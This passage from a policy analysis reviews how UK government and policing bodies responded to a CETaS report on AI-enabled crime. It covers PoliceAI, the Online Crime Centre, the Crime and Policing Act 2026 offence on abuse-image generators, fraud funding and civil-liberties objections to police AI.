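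The Centre did not say how large the rise was, and some attackers may just have changed their tools. But the report is based on incidents at real organisations, so it is better evidence of harm than forum posts or laboratory tests.

It also supports the sceptics on one important point, because the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already obtain. This matches the broader judgement in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

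Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sources cover different periods and different offenders. Hughes and colleagues studied the underground forums up to the end of 2025 and left out states and serious organised crime, while the Centre described incidents from September 2026 onwards. The new evidence partly fits the theory of Hughes and colleagues, who expected criminals to adapt tools from legitimate industry instead of inventing their own. Their finding that AI had caused little disruption looks weaker. It rested partly on the lack of a secondary market in AI tools and services, and illegal resale of model access is such a market. The resale also suggests that attackers now think AI gives them an advantage worth paying for.

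The methods are old, but the Centre says that an attacker's agents can now find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes. Such weaknesses might once have gone unnoticed for years because nobody took the trouble to look. The agents are easy to detect for now, though the Centre warns that future versions may be stealthier. It also says that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

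## What the report recommended and what the government and police did

The National Crime Agency made no commitments in its reply to CETaS. In April 2025, Connor Jones reported in The Register that an agency spokesperson had welcomed the attention to the issue and said the recommendations would be "closely examined". The spokesperson added that the agency had highlighted criminals' use of AI in its annual threat assessment that March. The agency also told The Stack that Alex Murray, the national policing lead for AI, was overseeing a strategy to tackle the criminal use of AI and to use AI to make law enforcement more productive. The agency does not seem to have published the result of its examination, so later announcements are the only evidence of what became of each recommendation.

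### The AI Crime Taskforce

CETaS recommended that the Home Office fund a taskforce in the National Crime Agency's National Cyber Crime Unit to serve as the single point of contact on AI-enabled crime. According to UKAuthority, the taskforce would collect data from law enforcement bodies on criminals' methods and tools and where these were spreading. It would also identify what was hindering criminals' use of AI and try to strengthen those obstacles with national security agencies and industry.

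There is no public record of anyone setting it up. In October 2025 an MP asked about progress towards a collective response to AI-enabled crime. Jake Richards (2025) replied for the Ministry of Justice in *Artificial Intelligence: Crime* that a group of officials and criminal justice bodies was "actively considering" the risks to the justice system and a joint response.

The closest equivalent came on 10 June 2026, when the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, with a Threat Hub for criminal misuse of AI. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, hosts the centre. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the heads of the police forces, says in *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) that PoliceAI has around 50 employees and £75 million from the Home Office over three years.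 According to the government's launch statement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the centre leads the police response to AI-enabled crime through the hub. Neither document gives the hub's own staff or budget, but the hub is probably small, since those 50 people also work on case files, CCTV and stolen tools.

The Online Crime Centre, which the National Crime Agency leads with the Home Office, took on another part of the taskforce's job. The agency piloted it during 2025–26, according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC annual report 2025-2026*, and it opened in April 2026. Police, intelligence agencies, banks, mobile networks and technology companies share data there to block online crime in bulk. Its first targets are high-volume cybercrime and fraud, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK launches new anti-fraud strategy*.

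| | Taskforce proposed by CETaS | PoliceAI Threat Hub | Online Crime Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit | College of Policing | NCA and Home Office |
| Money | Home Office | A share of PoliceAI's £75m | £31m |
| Crimes | AI-enabled crime | AI-enabled crime | Online fraud and cybercrime, with or without AI |
| Data | Criminals' use of AI, from across UK law enforcement | Better police recording of AI-enabled crime | Signs of fraud shared with industry |
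| Obstacles to criminals | Map them and raise them | Deepfake detection tools and training | Removal of accounts and websites |

Neither body has a stated duty to study how criminals adopt AI and what stops them. Dividing the work between them could also cause practical problems. A detective who finds a new AI tool in a fraud case would presumably tell the Threat Hub, but the banks and platforms that could act on the discovery work with the Online Crime Centre.

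Academics have done some of the mapping instead. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summarises research which found that the most pressing risks come from legitimate companies' own insecure AI agents and AI-written code, rather than from criminals' use of AI. If that is right, software companies would have to build some of the most useful barriers. However, the rise in AI-driven attacks in autumn 2026 makes it harder to treat criminals' use of AI as the lesser risk.

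It is unclear how much the CETaS report influenced any of this. The police and government papers launching PoliceAI do not mention it. But PoliceAI, which took on part of the report's recommendations, grew out of the NPCC's AI portfolio. Murray, who led that portfolio and had the most reason to examine the recommendations closely, became PoliceAI's interim director.

### A database of misused AI tools

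CETaS also wanted law enforcement to log every AI tool that criminals misused and the taskforce to keep a central database of them. No such database is publicly known. In its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Home Office promises that the Threat Hub will improve the recording of AI-enabled crime. That would help, but recording which model a blackmailer used and how is much more useful than recording only that they used AI. PoliceAI is also building a public register, but it will list the AI tools that the police use.

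The government's figures show why a shared record matters. Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Fraud*, told Parliament that the government had no estimate of the full cost of AI-enabled fraud. He could give only the losses from reports that mentioned suspected AI use, which were £4.55 million in 2024. The City of London Police later gave a figure of £1.2 million for the financial year 2024–25. The two periods share nine months, so if both figures count the same thing, at least £3.35 million of the losses must have fallen in January to March 2024. One large case could explain this, but the two counts may have used different definitions.

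### Police adoption of AI

The report's recommendation that police rapidly adopt AI has the most funding. Police had already begun to do this. In February 2025, Jarvis (2025), in *National Crime Agency*, described the agency's AI projects as productivity improvements, such as automating case management and back-office work in finance and human resources. The Home Office also gave forces more than £50 million for AI across 2024–25 and 2025–26, including for facial recognition vans, redaction software and deepfake detection.

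The government's white paper on police reform in January 2026 set aside a much larger sum, £115 million over three years, for AI and automation. Of this, £75 million is for the PoliceAI centre, and the rest is for items such as call handling, redaction, automation software and 40 more facial recognition units. *Police Reform at a Glance*, by the defence and security think tank RUSI, incorrectly allocates the full £115 million to PoliceAI. A separate £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million.

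Most of PoliceAI's first-year projects help officers deal with crimes that have already happened. Forces will pilot a tool that prepares and checks case files, with a national rollout to follow in 2027, and up to ten forces will test tools for sorting and summarising digital evidence. The government says that in one kidnapping case software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. Another project will identify and categorise child sexual abuse images, which should speed up investigations and reduce the number officers have to look at.

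These are good uses of AI, but CETaS had also asked for AI that disrupts criminal networks. The fraud strategy of March 2026 comes closer to that. Which?'s *What is the government's new Fraud Strategy* describes a plan to trial an AI tool with the City of London Police and the National Crime Agency to help investigate online scams and take them down. Law enforcement will also use AI to find suspicious bank transfers, and will use chatbots that pose as victims to gather intelligence on fraudsters.

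Getting 43 separately run forces to use the same software by 2027 would be fast for British policing, but slow compared with fraudsters, who can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

### Europol and cooperation abroad

CETaS called for a working group on AI-enabled crime within Europol's cybercrime taskforce. According to Lancaster University, its purpose would be to make sure that countries deter, disrupt and pursue criminal groups in compatible ways. The British papers on PoliceAI don't mention any steps towards setting up the working group, and it is unclear whether Europol has done so. Britain is outside the EU, so it could press for the working group but not create it alone.

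The government's recent international work has concentrated on fraud in general. In *Economic Crime Plan launched* (Hanson, 2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson cited a £1 million British contribution to a global fraud summit in Vienna in March 2026, and agreements with Nigeria, Vietnam, Cambodia and Ghana. These efforts may do more against romance scams than a committee on AI would, because many of the scammers work in compounds in South-East Asia. But they do little to help European police agree on how to record or investigate criminal uses of AI.

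### Intelligence assessments and misuse testing

The report recommended regular assessments of AI misuse, which would be more specific than the yearly assessment of serious and organised crime that the National Crime Agency already produced. The agency has not published a separate series on AI. Its *National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) replaced chapters on each kind of crime with five broad areas, including online environments and finance. This structure suits a technology that criminals use for many different offences. But the agency chose to emphasise what had changed in 2025 "rather than providing a baseline", and anyone checking the CETaS forecast most needs a baseline. The agency may produce more detailed assessments that it does not publish.

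CETaS also recommended that this intelligence guide the testing of AI models and that the AI Security Institute make fraud an immediate priority. This recommendation came closest to being carried out in full. The Institute published its evaluation of fraud scenarios in February 2026, less than eleven months after the report.

The UK AI Security Institute was already working on criminal misuse when CETaS published its report, so the report did not start that work. The Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a programme that goes well beyond fraud advice. Its researchers analyse anonymised records of how people use models, ask experts to play the part of criminals, and plan to test consumer apps built on larger models. The Institute was also recruiting people to build tests of AI agents and of models that handle sound and images, which its fraud evaluation did not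 cover.

### The offence on AI image generators

The most specific new law on AI-enabled crime also predates the report. Lawal and Jones record that participants at the CETaS workshop on 12 March 2025 were already discussing the Crime and Policing Bill and its offence on AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material.

The offence closes a gap in the existing laws, which covered AI-made images but not the models built to produce them. Some offenders sell models they have trained on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. In its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Home Office cites a webpage that linked to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

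Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating these images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers renting out access to a model as well as selling copies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People accused of possession have a defence if they can prove that they received the "thing" without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

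The words "made or adapted" limit the offence, so a general-purpose image model that someone misuses falls outside it. The Home Office says that it does not intend to criminalise AI developers. The Act also gives the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, their own defences, and it allows ministers to authorise other organisations to test models for dangerous capabilities.

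The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's collection of papers on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but this did not bring the offence into force. In the official text of 25 August 2026, sections 72 to 74, which cover England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland, still had no start date. Unless ministers have set one since, prosecutors must still rely on the older laws about the images themselves. By contrast, the Home Office says a ban on tools for making intimate images of people without their consent has applied since May 2026.

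### The fraud strategy and the Economic Crime Plan

The March 2026 fraud strategy provides £250 million over three years, and its main new institution is the Online Crime Centre. On 3 December 2026 the government added an Economic Crime Plan, which links its strategies on fraud, money laundering and corruption, according to EconoTimes' *UK Government Says It Launched Economic Crime Plan on Dec. 3* (2026). EconoTimes also found that official documents give different totals for anti-money-laundering work between 2026 and 2029. The Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026) announced £500 million and 500 new officers in September.

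The money-laundering spending could matter a good deal for AI-enabled fraud, although the Home Office did not present it as AI policy. Gangs that use AI still have to launder their takings. If laundering is one of the bottlenecks that CETaS wanted mapped, 500 officers working on it may limit AI-enabled fraud more than any control on chatbots. Campaigners were waiting for results, and Kambo (2026) wrote in *Civil society statement on the publication of the Economic Crime Plan* that the plan must bring "a step change" in the fight against economic crime.

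### Disruption or legislation

CETaS argued that legislation might deter criminals in the long term but that the police needed "a more robust and direct approach", centred on their own use of AI. The delay in starting the image-generator offence supports the point that legislation is a long-term measure. The offence was already before Parliament when the report came out, but police still could not use it nearly seventeen months later.

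Direct action has also produced results. Hanson says that data sharing through the Online Crime Centre led to the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 fraudulent websites, and that cooperation with Cambodia closed a scam centre where 7,000 people worked. RUSI's *Charting the Future of Organised Crime* describes how police infiltrate criminal services and destroy trust between their users, as the National Crime Agency did when it led the operation against the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024.

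But Hanson's figures cover what the authorities removed, and fraudsters can open new accounts. Ransomware gangs hit several large British companies the year after the LockBit operation. The new institutions also came no sooner than the law. The Online Crime Centre opened in April 2026, the same month the Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent, and PoliceAI followed in June.

The successes also give little support to the AI-driven approach that CETaS favoured, since Hanson attributes them to shared data and diplomacy and does not mention police AI. Direct action also needs a legal basis. CMS's *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?* questions whether agencies and companies can share data efficiently while complying with the rules, and says that the Home Office plans to ask for evidence on the barriers. CETaS was right that police should not wait for Parliament,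 but in this case better legislation on data sharing could make disruption faster.

### Objections to police AI

The civil liberties group Liberty objects that AI has spread through police work "without oversight, testing, and transparency". In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, it singles out systems that predict where crime will happen or who will commit it, and considers them discriminatory. It wants compulsory independent testing, a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision, and a right for the people affected to know about and challenge such decisions. It also wants an independent regulator to enforce these rules.

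Some of this concern comes from within policing. A Police Federation report from February 2025, cited by The Stack, found too little public information about which AI tools forces had and how they used them. When an MP asked for a list of the companies supplying AI to the police and the National Crime Agency, the policing minister replied that forces buy their own tools (*National Crime Agency and Police*, Jones, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in governance and transparency in the Metropolitan Police's trial of software from the American company Palantir.

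Lawal and Jones raise a subtler problem they call "chaining". An intelligence tool might flag a suspect, an officer might then search that person's phone, and a different tool might summarise the contents for court. Each tool could perform well in its own test and still pass on an error that the defence cannot trace.

The government responds that a national centre can test tools more thoroughly than 43 forces working separately. It promises independent tests for accuracy and bias, and says people will keep making the decisions. The public register will list what each tool does, its risks and how the force reduces them. The government promised a first version by autumn 2026. The NPCC had already issued a set of principles called the AI Covenant and a checklist for responsible use, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals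 quicker* (2026).

This deals fairly well with accuracy, because one competent test of a translation tool is better than dozens of hurried ones. It deals less well with accountability. PoliceAI is responsible for spreading AI through the police as well as checking it, and chief officers, not PoliceAI, decide whether using a particular tool is ethical. The Home Office also expects the register to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which could keep some of the most sensitive tools off it. The regulator Liberty proposed could inspect those tools without publishing their details, but the Home Office's plans for PoliceAI do not include such a regulator.
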